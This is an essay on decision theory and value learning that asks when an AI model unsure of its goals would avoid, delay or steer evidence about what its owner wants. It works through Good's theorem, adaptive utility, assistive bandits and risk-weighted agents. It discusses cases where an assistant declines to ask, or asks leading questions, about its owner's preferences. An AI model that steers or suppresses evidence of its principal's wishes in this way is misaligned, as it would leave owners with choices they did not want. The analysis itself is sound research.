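# When agents that learn their own objectives have reason to avoid or steer evidence about them

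## Why free evidence normally helps an agent that is unsure of its goals

A value learner is an agent that is unsure what its objective is and learns about it from evidence. This evidence usually comes from what people ask for, what they choose and what they later correct. The more familiar design in artificial intelligence has no such uncertainty. A programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each course of events a number, and the machine tries to make that number as large as possible. This works badly when people cannot write down exactly what they want, and in most settings they cannot. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell therefore proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine would start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as its ultimate source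 of information about them.

An agent that is unsure of its goals seems to have every reason to listen to people, since they have the information it needs. Decision theorists proved decades before such agents existed that, roughly, a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence. But the theorem holds only under certain conditions, which an agent that is learning its goals may not meet.

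Take a software assistant whose owner types "get me a train to Leeds on Friday morning". One train is fast and expensive and another is slow and cheap, and the owner has not mentioned which matters more, speed or money. The assistant could simply ask. It could also do one of three other things, and it helps to keep them apart:

- It could *avoid* the evidence, by booking the fast train and never asking.
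- It could *delay* the evidence until after the choice that the evidence bears on, by buying a non-refundable ticket and then asking how the owner feels about the price.
- It could *steer* the evidence, by influencing which evidence arrives or how it comes out. "You'll want the fast one, I take it?" is steering, and so is leaving the slow train off the list.

None of these is bad in itself. If the assistant is 99% sure of the answer, the question wastes the owner's time. If the ticket is free to change, booking first and waiting for a complaint is sensible. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that explicitly calculates whether asking is worthwhile. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often calculated that asking first had no benefit. And anyone who asks a question has to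 choose its wording. The worrying cases are those in which the agent, by its own reckoning, does better because it knows less, finds out later, or hears one answer rather than another.

### Good's theorem

I. J. Good, a British statistician, published the theorem in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Suppose a horse has one chance of winning given that the champion jockey rides it, and another given that fact plus much else about the race. On the view of probability Ayer was attacking, each number is correct relative to its own evidence, so it is unclear why anyone should bet using the second.

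Good answered by considering how agents use probabilities to choose between acts. Suppose an agent must choose between several acts and can first see the result of an experiment for free. Seeing the result before choosing has at least as much expected utility as choosing now, and strictly more unless some single act would be best whatever the result. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

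To write this down, let $p(s)$ be the agent's probability that the world is in state $s$, and let $u(a,s)$ be the value of act $a$ in that state. The experiment has several possible results $e$, exactly one of which will occur. After seeing $e$, the agent conditionalizes, which is the standard Bayesian rule for changing probabilities: its new probability for $s$ is its old probability for $s$ on the supposition that $e$ is true, $p(s\mid e) = p(s,e)/p(e)$. The value of choosing now is

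$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s),$$

the value of looking first is

$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_e p(e)\,\max_a \sum_s p(s\mid e)\,u(a,s),$$

and the theorem is that $V_{\text{look}} \ge V_{\text{now}}$. The difference between the two is the value of information: how much better the agent expects to do by seeing the evidence before it chooses.

The proof is short. Since $p(e)\,p(s\mid e)$ is just the probability of $s$ and $e$ together, the two quantities become

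$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_e \max_a \sum_s p(s,e)\,u(a,s), \qquad V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_e \sum_s p(s,e)\,u(a,s).$$

The two expressions contain the same terms and differ only in whether the agent picks an act separately for each result or one act for all results. An agent that picks separately can still choose the act that looks best now every time, which gives it exactly $V_{\text{now}}$. If any result makes a different act better, the agent can switch to that act when it sees that result, which raises the total above $V_{\text{now}}$.

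Others found this result before Good. Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version, and points to another in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the first published version to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, and notes that economists usually cite David Blackwell's 1951 work. Hosiasson's result was more general than Good's. It says that if one free source of evidence always gives the agent at least as much information as another, it is never worth less. Choosing between looking and not looking is the special case in which the second source gives no information.

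True evidence can mislead, and an agent can end up worse off for having looked. The theorem rules out only expecting, beforehand, to lose by looking. In an example of Pettigrew's, someone thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in has a utility of 8 whatever the weather, while going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so without more evidence they stay in. If they learn that it is not raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10, so they go out. If it is in fact windy, they get 6 instead of 8. But before they find out whether it is raining, the expected utility of looking is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 8$, or about 9.3, compared with 8 for staying in without looking.

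Unreliable evidence can help too. *Decision Networks and VPI*, a set of Berkeley lecture slides by Russell and Song, gives the example of a weather forecast that is often wrong. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 100 in sun and 0 in rain, while taking it is worth 20 in sun and 70 in rain. The chance of sun is 70%, so without a forecast the best choice is to leave the umbrella, for an expected 70. The forecast predicts bad weather on 77% of rainy days and 17% of sunny ones, or 35% of the time overall. After a bad forecast, the best choice is to take the umbrella, for an expected 53. After a good forecast, it is to leave the umbrella, for an expected 89. Weighted by how often each forecast occurs, the average is 76.4, so the forecast is worth 6.4 more than having none.

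### An unknown preference is one more unknown fact

In all of these examples, the agent knows what it values and is unsure only about the world. A value learner is unsure about its own utility function, but there is a simple way to turn this into uncertainty about the world.

Let $\theta$ stand for what the owner wants. A state is now a pair $(w,\theta)$, where $w$ is the condition of the world, such as the weather or the train timetable. Let $u(a,(w,\theta))$ be how good act $a$ is, in world $w$, for a person who wants $\theta$. The assistant knows this function completely. Its aim of giving the owner what the owner wants stays fixed, while its beliefs about what the owner wants change. Good's proof doesn't depend on what the states describe, so it still applies.

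In the train example, the assistant is 60% sure the owner wants the fast train (A) and 40% sure the owner wants the slow one (B). The right train is worth 10 and the wrong one 0.

| | Owner wants A (60%) | Owner wants B (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book A now | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Book B now | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Ask, then book what the owner says | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Acting now is worth 6. A free and truthful answer raises that to 10, because the assistant then books the right train whichever answer it hears. The value of information is therefore 4. The assistant should ask if the owner's lost time and irritation amount to less than 4, and book A without asking if they amount to more.

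People do not always answer truthfully or carefully. Suppose the owner, skimming messages on a phone, gives the right answer only 80% of the time. The assistant then books the right train 80% of the time, so asking gives an expected value of 8, compared with 6 without asking. At 55% reliability, asking adds nothing, because the assistant would still think A more likely after hearing "B" and would book A regardless. Asking never lowers the expected value, as long as the assistant knows how unreliable the owner is and treats the answer only as evidence of what the owner said. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, illustrates this last condition with a charming stranger who offers tips at a racetrack. A listener learns that the stranger named a particular horse, which is true even if the stranger is lying, but does not learn that the horse is likely to win.

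Researchers now build assistants on this plan. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant keeps a small set of guesses about what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the answers a question might bring, and asks only if the expected result of acting on the answer, minus the cost of the exchange, is better than that of acting at once. They show that, before costs, asking is never worth less than acting at once, provided the assistant searches over enough candidate actions. This is Good's inequality with an allowance for approximation. On a test of household planning, the assistant reached preference satisfaction rates of 56 to 59%, against 44% for a model specially trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. A language model played the user, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method copes with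 real people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, from October 2026, is a second recent example. It starts from the same value-of-information account and traces it back to older research on preference elicitation, in which each query has a cost and each answer improves later decisions.

Ordinary chatbots do not automatically behave this way. In the same experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, general-purpose reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as the researchers increased their reasoning effort. Good's theorem describes what an ideal agent would do, and showing that a given system resembles one requires separate evidence.

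Treating preferences as hidden facts also works in problems much larger than the example with two trains. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. They modeled the task as an assistance game, in which a person and an AI share an objective that only the person knows. Here the objective was one of roughly $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, and the assistant had to infer it by watching the person build. In one episode, the assistant made the walls too tall. When the person broke a single block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the remaining extra blocks. A simulated builder working alone finished 71% of the house and placed or broke about 200 blocks. With the assistant's help, it finished 80% and placed or broke 158.

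Laidlaw and colleagues used an earlier result showing that, if the designer holds the person's strategy fixed, the two-player game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem with a hidden fact to discover. This is the same move as putting $\theta$ into the state. It also assumes that the person does not change strategy in response to what the assistant finds out.

### An agent cannot plan its own change of mind

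Within its conditions, the theorem shows that an agent gains nothing by avoiding or delaying free evidence. An answer that arrives after the agent has bought the ticket can't help it choose the ticket, so for that choice a late answer is the same as no answer, and neither is better than a free answer that arrives in time. Hosiasson's version also covers one kind of steering, since it shows that an agent gains nothing by choosing a vague question when a sharper one is also free.

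The other kind of steering is to push for a particular answer. Suppose owners who want the fast train are easier to please, so the assistant would be better off if its owner were one of them. Could it arrange to become convinced that its owner wants the fast train?

A Bayesian agent cannot expect to. Before the evidence comes in, the average of the beliefs it might end up with, each weighted by its probability, is exactly the belief it holds already:

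$$\sum_e p(e)\,p(s\mid e) = \sum_e p(s,e) = p(s).$$

With the owner who answers correctly 80% of the time, the assistant expects to hear "A" with probability 0.56, which would raise its confidence in A from 60% to about 86%, and "B" with probability 0.44, which would lower it to about 27%. The weighted average of these two results is 60%, the same as its current confidence. By choosing a different question, the assistant can change the possible results and their probabilities, but not their average. For example, if a question has a 90% chance of raising its confidence to 65%, the remaining 10% must lower it to 15%.

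The assistant does not benefit from asking a leading question. If it phrases the question so that every owner says yes, it knows that it did so, and the answer does not change its beliefs about what the owner wants. Even if it could convince itself that the owner wants A, this would not help, because its utility depends on what the owner really wants. If the owner wants B, the assistant would book the wrong train.

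Skyrms shows that this fact about averages is enough to prove Good's theorem without describing how the evidence arises. A graph of the value of the assistant's best act against its probability for A is V-shaped. The value is 10 when the assistant is certain either way, 5 when A and B are equally likely, and 6 when the probability of A is 60%. Evidence can move the assistant's probability to either side of 60%, but the average stays at 60%. On a V-shaped curve, or any curve that never bends downwards, the average height of the spread-out points cannot be lower than the height at their average probability. For the 80% reliable owner, the two heights are about 8.6 and 7.3, and their weighted average is 8, the same figure as before.

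This second proof works only if the agent expects evidence to cause the coming change in its beliefs in the right way. If it expects its beliefs to shift in some direction on average, it does not regard that change as learning.

### What the theorem needs

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". That is fair if the conclusion is stated without its presuppositions, so they need to be explicit. Six of them matter for a value learner, and the nine cases that follow test them.

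1. **The agent maximises expected utility.** It ranks its options by their probability-weighted average value and takes the top one. An agent with some other rule, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, may turn down free evidence.

2. **The agent is certain that it will conditionalize and then act on the result.** Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make them update on the *opposite* of whatever they observe. That prisoner has good reason not to look. Neth stresses that the condition concerns what the agent believes beforehand: an agent that always updates perfectly, but is not sure that it will, does not satisfy it.

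3. **The evidence is free.** It costs nothing to get, and it changes neither the options nor what the outcomes are worth. Real questions often fail this in a dull way, as when the fast train sells out before the owner replies. Evidence that is unpleasant to have fails it too.

4. **The agent's acts do not change the fact it is learning about.** Skyrms takes an illustration from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment. He is sure that it is dry, he explains, because he lit it a little while ago to check. With a value learner the fact in question is a person's preference, and preferences can be at least as delicate as matches. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that merely proposing a plan to someone might alter what they want.

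5. **Nobody else responds to what the agent learns.** Suppose the assistant is haggling with a seller on its owner's behalf, and the seller can see that it has just found out how badly the owner wants the goods. The price may well go up. The information is as accurate as ever, and the assistant could still have done better without it.

6. **The candidate objectives share a common scale.** The table above counts 10 for a satisfied lover of fast trains and 10 for a satisfied lover of slow ones, and averages the two as if they were the same sort of 10. Boutilier (2003) warns that when an agent averages over possible utility functions in this way, its decisions depend on exactly how each function is written down.

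## An agent that learns its tastes by trying things

The assistant booking a train can ask its owner, who already knows whether speed or money matters more. Asking helps less when the owner doesn't know either. The economist Herbert Simon remarked that a creature can't tell how well it likes cheese before it has eaten any. Cyert and DeGroot proposed a theory of this situation, called adaptive utility, in the 1970s and applied it in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987). In this theory, a decision maker has several possible utility functions, assigns a probability to each, and makes a series of choices that can reveal which one is true.

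Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, labels each possible utility function with a "state of mind" $\theta$. The adaptive utility of an option $d$ is its average value over the states of mind:

$$U(d) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u(d\mid\theta).$$

The decision maker's true tastes stay fixed throughout, and experience changes only the probabilities $p(\theta)$.

This uncertainty makes no difference in a one-off choice, because the decision maker picks the option with the highest average utility, as they would if they were certain that the averaged utility function was theirs. In a series of choices, the first can produce information that improves the later ones, so it can be right to start with an option that looks worse.

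### When a trial is worth its price

Suppose someone eats lunch at the same canteen several times. Option *a* is a familiar dish worth 5 each time. Option *b* is a new dish that is equally likely to be worth 10 every time or −6 every time, and they find out which by tasting it once.

For a single lunch, *b* is worth 2 on average, so the diner takes *a*. If there are more lunches to come, a diner who tries *b* first can then have whichever dish is better. The better dish is equally likely to be worth 10 or 5, so each later lunch is worth 7.5 on average.

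| Lunches | Never try *b* | Try *b* first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 17 |
| 4 | 20 | 24.5 |

The trial lowers the value of the first lunch by 3, from 5 to 2, and what the diner learns is worth 2.5 at each later lunch. The trial is therefore worthwhile if at least two lunches remain after it, but not if only one does. Cyert and DeGroot describe early exploration as an investment whose return is information. A diner with only two lunches in total is right to avoid the trial, and this does not conflict with Good's theorem, because the theorem covers only free information. If a friend with identical tastes could tell the diner before the first lunch what the trial would reveal, the diner should listen, however few lunches remained.

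A long horizon can justify trying something that the agent will probably dislike. In Houlding's example, an apple is worth 1 and an unfamiliar banana is worth either 0 or 2. With $n$ choices to make, the decision maker should try the banana first whenever the probability of disliking it is below $n/(n+1)$. With nine choices, someone who is 89% sure they will dislike the banana should still try it first.

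The example assumes that a single taste tells the agent for certain whether it likes *b*, but one taste could mislead, perhaps because the banana was under-ripe. Suppose that each taste of *b* at the canteen points to the truth only 80% of the time. Over three lunches, trying *b* first is then worth about 14.3, less than the 15 from never trying it. Over four, it is worth about 20.7, more than the 20 from never trying it. So a less informative test needs a longer horizon to be worthwhile.

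Putting the test off makes it less valuable. A diner with three lunches who waits until the second to try *b* gets 14.5, which is worse than trying it at once or never trying it. Trying *b* at the last lunch has no value as information, since no choice remains for it to improve. Houlding shows that, in general, a given piece of information can only lose value as it arrives later in a series. An agent that is going to test an option should therefore do it early, unless waiting will make the test less of a sacrifice or more informative.

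An agent can still have good reason to delay an *action* until it has seen the evidence. Houlding describes a manager with an unreliable machine who is unsure how much its failures will matter. Replacing it is irreversible and costs 1.5 if done in the first of three periods, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. If the manager treats the average of the possible costs of failure as certain, replacing the machine at once is best. But keeping it for one period shows the manager whether the failures are better or worse than expected, and deciding after that lowers the expected loss to about 1.4.

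Houlding also disputes Cyert and DeGroot's claim that an agent who expects to learn about its tastes should choose differently in the first round, even if the same information will arrive whatever it chooses. Houlding replies that expected learning matters only when the choice affects what the agent learns. This is right about the canteen but not about the machine. If the friend will reveal the answer after the first lunch anyway, the diner should have *a* first, for a total of 12.5 over two lunches, rather than *b*, for 9.5. But even if the manager would learn the same thing either way, it would still be better to wait, because replacing the machine at once leaves nothing to decide when the information comes.

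### Trial aversion

*Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) introduces another reason for avoiding something new. Trial aversion is a reluctance to choose options whose utility is highly uncertain. It resembles risk aversion, which is a dislike of not knowing what you will get, but it can arise even when you know exactly what you will get, because you may not know how much you will like it.

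The formal definition treats the state of mind as a number, with higher numbers meaning that the person likes the outcome $r$ more. A decision maker is trial averse towards $r$ if

$$u(r\mid E[\theta]) > E[u(r\mid\theta)],$$

where $E$ means the average. In words, the outcome would be worth more to someone certain of having the average state of mind than it is to someone unsure which state is theirs. This happens when the graph of utility against $\theta$ bends downwards. If the graph is straight, the person is trial neutral, and if it bends upwards, trial seeking.

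Houlding illustrates this with three equally likely states of mind, numbered $\theta = 1, 2, 3$. An apple is always worth 1, and a banana is worth the same in state 2, the average state. If the banana's value is $\ln(\theta/2)+1$, its possible values are about 0.3, 1 and 1.4, which average 0.9, so the decision maker takes the apple. If its value is $e^\theta-e^2+1$, the average is about 3.7, so the decision maker takes the banana. The strength of the aversion can be measured like risk aversion, by how sharply the curve of value against $\theta$ bends relative to its slope.

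A trial-averse agent is less likely to try an uncertain option to learn about it. Houlding expects it to need a longer series before a trial becomes worthwhile, but leaves open exactly how the required length depends on trial aversion. By Good's theorem, such an agent would still accept free information about its tastes.

The definition is weak because the numbers attached to states of mind are partly arbitrary. Replacing the three states' numbers with their logarithms turns the first banana's graph into a straight line, so the same person facing the same choices is now trial neutral. What remains under any numbering is that this banana's possible loss compared with an apple is larger than its possible gain, and the ordinary average already takes that into account.

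There is also little evidence that real people are trial averse. Houlding cites work by Erdem and Keane on detergent purchases by 3,000 American households, which found that uncertainty about brands discouraged shoppers from buying unfamiliar ones. But those shoppers were unsure what the detergents would do, rather than what they wanted from a detergent. Houlding also points out that people often order meals they have never tasted.

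### Putting different tastes on one scale

The canteen calculation averaged a 10 from one possible utility function with a −6 from another. Suppose we halve every value under the hypothesis that the diner dislikes *b* and leave the values under the other hypothesis unchanged. Now *a* is worth 2.5 and *b* −3 to a diner who dislikes *b*. That diner would still choose *a* over *b* and make all the same choices between gambles.

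Over two lunches, never trying *b* is now worth 3.75 each time, or 7.5 in total. Trying *b* first is worth 3.5 at the first lunch and 6.25 at the second, or 9.75 in total. The diner should therefore try *b* first, which they should have avoided before the change.

The information is worth 2.5 on either scale, because it helps the diner only if they turn out to like *b*. The expected loss from the trial falls from 3 to 0.25, because halving the values halves what the diner loses by tasting a dish they dislike. Even a 10% reduction would have reversed the decision.

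This is the common-scale problem, the sensitivity that Boutilier warns about. A person's preferences determine their utility function only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. Changing either one doesn't affect any decision when there is only one utility function. But when an agent averages over several possible utility functions, the average depends on the relative sizes of their units, which the preferences within each hypothesis don't determine. Good's theorem holds on every scale, but most evidence takes time or other resources to gather, and whether it is worth gathering can depend on the scale.

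As Houlding describes it, Boutilier's solution is to assume "extremum equivalence", meaning that every possible utility function has the same best and worst outcomes and assigns them the same two values, say 1 and 0. The canteen's two dishes don't satisfy this, since *b* is the better dish on one hypothesis and the worse on the other. Adding an outcome that is certainly better than both and one that is certainly worse would help, but the decision maker would also have to assume that these extremes matter equally under every hypothesis, which someone unsure how much they care about food could not do.

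Houlding's construction drops the assumption. The decision maker considers pairs of an outcome and a state of mind, and assigns 1 to the best pair overall and 0 to the worst. The value of any other pair is the probability $p$ at which the decision maker would be indifferent between having that pair for certain and a gamble that gives the best pair with probability $p$ and the worst pair otherwise. If the shape of each utility function is already known, the decision maker only needs to do this for that function's best and worst outcomes.

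For instance, a patient may be unsure whether they care only about recovering quickly, or equally about recovery and side effects. They judge that the best and worst pairs of result and state of mind both involve the first state of mind, so its utility function runs from 0 to 1. By comparing gambles, they might place the best result in the second state of mind at 0.7 and the worst at 0.2, which fixes the whole second function.

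This works mathematically, but the patient can't check their judgements about these gambles against any real choice, because nobody can choose to receive a treatment *and* a different set of priorities. Houlding concedes that someone who could value every pair this way would have much less reason to use adaptive utility, which is meant for people who don't know their preferences. The construction shows what information would solve the problem, but not where a machine with several candidate objectives would get it.

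### Learning from someone who is still learning

Watching the diner can also mislead an assistant. Over two lunches, the diner sensibly chooses *a* both times, whether or not they would have liked *b*. An assistant that took these choices as a settled preference would keep ordering *a* indefinitely.

Researchers study this using "bandit" problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards are unknown. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) shows how an observer can infer a learner's current reward estimates from its choice probabilities. Without additional information, the observer can recover only those estimates, not the true rewards. In the canteen, the observer could recover the 2 that the diner expects from *b*, but not the 10 or −6 that *b* is really worth to them. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) shows a related limit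 for a recommender system that observes only whether users accept or reject its suggestions. Finding the best item is inherently harder when users are still exploring than in the standard problem, where the system observes the rewards.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a robot assistant acts on a person's behalf. In each round, the person requests an option, the robot chooses that option or another, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees the requests but never the rewards. If the person already knows what they like and makes only random mistakes in their requests, the robot can give them whatever they have requested most often and make only a limited number of mistakes itself. If the person is still learning, the same policy can fail permanently. One unlucky experience can put them off a good option, and the robot then keeps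 supplying the alternative, so they never get the experience that would change their mind.

The robot can solve this problem by arranging some of the evidence itself. It can supply every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise follow the person's most common request. If the person most often requests whatever has been best on average so far, the share of bad choices then falls towards zero. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a robot trained to help a person who was still learning their tastes first tried out options on their behalf, then watched what they requested, and then acted on what it had inferred. A robot trained to help someone with settled tastes skipped the first stage. Trying out options is a form of steering, but it makes both the robot and the person better informed.

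The people who learn best alone aren't always the easiest for a robot to help. One simple strategy is to repeat an option after a success and switch after a failure. Someone who does this alone keeps making mistakes at a steady rate forever. But when every reward is either a success or a failure, the robot can infer from each request whether the last round succeeded, and together they can do as well as the best possible learner.

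How much an observer can infer depends on how the person explores. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, found that a learner's early experiments can reveal more than an expert's choices. An expert always picks the best option, which doesn't show how much worse the others are. The learners in the study try an option more often when it might still be the best, so an observer can use the number of attempts to estimate its value, and the estimates improve with more exploration.

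Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026) assume less about the learner than Guo and colleagues do, and can infer less. They consider any "no-regret" learner, one whose average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can infer from its behaviour which option is best, but in general not the values of the others. A learner who picks the same option from the start might like it far more than the others, or might like them all equally. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner explores.

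Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a stronger result for a learner who chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the learner's current estimate of the reward and $\beta$ measures how consistently the learner chooses the better option. If those estimates approach the truth quickly enough, the observer can estimate the differences between rewards from how often the learner picks each option, and the average error shrinks over time. But the observer needs to know $\beta$, because a learner who picks *a* three times as often as *b* values it more by about 1.1 if $\beta$ is 1, and by about 11 if $\beta$ is 0.1. Without $\beta$, the observer can't distinguish a careful chooser with a mild preference from an erratic one with a strong preference, so the choices alone don't supply the common scale either.

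## Agents that rationally turn down free evidence

The diner who never tries the new dish is avoiding the risk of bad lunches, and would gladly accept the same information free from a friend. Philosophers and economists have described four kinds of agent that would turn down even free information: one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, one with no single set of probabilities, one that is unsure it will update correctly, and one whose evidence will push its beliefs in a direction it can predict.

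Critics usually reply that an agent that turns down free evidence is flawed, and that a better agent would look at it. If they are right, the designer of a value learner only has to build one without the flaw. This reply is much more convincing in some of these cases than in others.

### Extra weight on bad outcomes

Suppose the train assistant can move its owner to the quiet carriage. It thinks the owner is equally likely to be pleased, which is worth +1, or annoyed, which is worth −1. Doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant can first ask the owner, who answers correctly 80% of the time, and asking is free.

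An assistant that maximises expected utility asks, because asking yields +0.3 on average and not asking yields at most 0. Half the time it hears yes and moves the owner, which is right in four out of five of those cases. Asking therefore gives it a 40% chance of +1, a 10% chance of −1 and a 50% chance of 0.

Now suppose the designers want something more cautious and follow the theory in the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). An agent of this kind has ordinary probabilities and utilities, plus a function $r$ that describes its attitude to risk. As Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains, the weight of an outcome depends on its own probability and also on the probability of getting something strictly better. If the possible utilities, from worst to best, are $u_1,\dots,u_n$, the risk-weighted expected utility is

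$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}).$$

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of getting at least that much. With $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. The main example in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) is $r(p)=p^2$, which reduces the weight of every improvement that isn't certain.

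With that function, moving the owner without asking is worth $-1+0.5^2\times 2=-0.5$, so the assistant does nothing and gets 0. If it asks and hears yes, moving the owner is worth $-1+0.8^2\times 2=+0.28$, so it goes ahead. If it hears no, it does nothing. Before it asks, it can see all this coming, and it values the whole plan at

$$-1+0.9^2\times 1+0.4^2\times 1=-0.03.$$

So the assistant prefers not to ask, because it weights the 10% chance of annoying its owner as 19% and the 40% chance of pleasing them as only 16%. It would even give up any amount of utility below 0.03 to avoid finding out what its owner wants.

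This agent fails the condition of maximising expected utility. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) traces refusals of free evidence to the risk that the evidence will mislead. The possible gains always make up for this risk for an expected-utility maximiser, but they may not for an agent that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows that any agent that violates "independence", a basic principle of expected utility theory, will turn down free evidence in some situations. Under independence, someone who prefers gamble B to gamble A should also prefer "B if a die lands six, otherwise C" to "A if it lands six, otherwise C". Suppose someone prefers B to A but prefers the die roll with A to the one with B. If they learn before choosing that the die landed six, they will pick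 B. Hearing the result therefore amounts to taking the die roll with B, which they like less, so they decline to hear it.

Many people have preferences like these. In a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais that Campbell-Moore and Salow use, many people prefer a certain $1,000 to a lottery that pays $2,000 on ten tickets in a hundred, $1,000 on 89 and nothing on one. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. Expected utility theory doesn't allow both preferences, but $r(p)=p^2$ does. If utility equals money, the lottery is worth about 990 to someone with this $r$, less than the certain $1,000, while the 10% chance of $2,000 is worth 20 and the 11% chance of $1,000 about 12. Suppose this person can find out, before choosing between the certain $1,000 and the lottery, whether their ticket is one of the eleven on which the two differ. If it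 is, the lottery is now worth about 1,650 to them, and they choose it. Looking therefore gives them the same payoffs as choosing the lottery, which they value less beforehand than the certain $1,000, so they would rather not look.

Wakker concludes from this that agents who violate independence are irrational, because a good theory of rational choice never leads anyone to decline free information. Wakker concedes that the argument may feel circular, because it sets aside any other reason for declining information as a change to the problem. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies to critics other than Wakker and maintains that risk-weighting agents are rational. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if this attitude to risk is rational, it can favour avoiding evidence not only in practical decisions but also when someone only wants accurate beliefs.

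Before asking, the assistant disapproves of moving the owner after a yes, but once it hears the yes, it approves. This disagreement between its earlier and later selves gives it a reason to refuse to ask. If it could commit to ignoring the answer, asking would be worth 0, the same as not asking, and it would have no reason to refuse.

The refusal also disappears if the assistant values the plan stage by stage. It then treats a yes as a prize worth 0.28 that it has an even chance of winning, so asking is worth $0.5^2\times 0.28=+0.07$. Wakker's argument doesn't cover such an agent. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, points out that the argument concerns cases where a gamble over gambles is equivalent to the single gamble you get by multiplying out the probabilities.

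Valuing plans by stages doesn't always stop an agent from turning down free evidence. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) cites experimental evidence that people are more averse to a risk when they see it resolve gradually, and models agents who value gambles by stages and prefer to learn everything at once. The assistant becomes one of these agents if its owner is sitting next to a screaming child, so that doing nothing is worth −0.9. If it doesn't ask, it moves the owner, which is worth −0.5. If it asks, a yes is worth 0.28 and a no leaves it with −0.9. Valued by stages, asking is worth about −0.6, so the assistant again prefers not to ask.

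The reply that the agent is at fault has some force for a machine, because its designers choose $r$. They can make it cautious in another way, by assigning a lower utility to annoying the owner. If that utility is −3 and the assistant maximises expected utility, it would still do nothing if it didn't ask, but asking is now worth $0.4-0.3=+0.1$, so it asks. But the owner may have Allais's preferences, which the designers can't remove, and an assistant that acts faithfully for such an owner will sometimes have to decline information on their behalf.

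### No single probability

A newly installed assistant may know nothing about its owner. Some philosophers think such an agent should keep a set of probability functions, each compatible with what it knows, rather than choose one arbitrarily. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that an agent that does this may pay to avoid free evidence.

In their example, two urns, X and Y, contain ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn and then draw a marble from it. The agent can bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. Every black marble missing from one urn is in the other, so every function in the set assigns black a probability of one half, and the bet is worth exactly 1.

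Before betting, the agent can find out which urn the coin chose. Suppose it is X. Urn X might hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the probability of black now ranges from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet from −1 to 3. The same happens if the coin chose Y. When evidence turns a sharp probability into a vague one, the effect is called dilation.

Gamma-maximin, a rule for choosing with vague probabilities, selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. An agent that follows it will decline the bet whichever urn it learns it has, and end up with 0. Betting without knowing the urn is worth 1, so the agent would pay up to 1 not to find out.

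This agent has no single expected utility, so, like the risk-weighting agent, it doesn't maximise expected utility. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discuss similar cases in a 2008 article called *Is Ignorance Bliss?* In a passage that Neth quotes, they write that the only theory they know of that never requires or permits paying to avoid free data is Bayesian decision theory with a single prior that meets a standard condition on infinite sets of possibilities. Some critics conclude that rational agents must have precise probabilities. A precise agent that treats the colours alike gives black a probability of one half even after learning that the urn is X, so it bets either way and loses nothing by looking. But it treats complete ignorance about X as if it were knowledge that half the marbles in X are black.

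Bradley and Steele think there are good reasons for imprecise beliefs, and blame gamma-maximin for the refusal of free evidence. They propose a more permissive rule, under which an agent may take any option unless every function in the set ranks some other option above it. Once the agent knows the urn, it may either bet or decline, since some functions rank betting higher and others rank declining higher.

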